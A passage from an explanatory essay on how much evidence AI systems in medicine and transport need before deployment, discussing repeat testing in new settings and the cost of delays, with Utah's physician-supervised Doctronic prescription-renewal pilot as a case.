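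Critics reply that the evidence often doesn't apply in a new setting. The same eye test's sensitivity, for example, fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in clinics. A taxi fleet's record in Phoenix can't show how it will drive in snow, and a mammography programme in another country may have different machines, patients and radiologists. This is a reason to repeat silent running in each new setting. Each repeat takes months rather than years if the organisation only needs to find large differences.

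How much harm a delay does depends on what people have in the meantime. Airliners already fly safely with two pilots, so waiting until 2030 costs airlines money but causes few if any deaths. In Utah, patients could use the AI while physicians still approved every renewal. That check would deprive patients of the tool only if there were too few physicians to keep up.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Faster renewals won't help the people in that 30% who can't afford their medicine. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to track whether patients get their refills on time and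 take them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The state could measure how many days the physician's approval adds to a renewal and how many patients run out of medicine while they wait.
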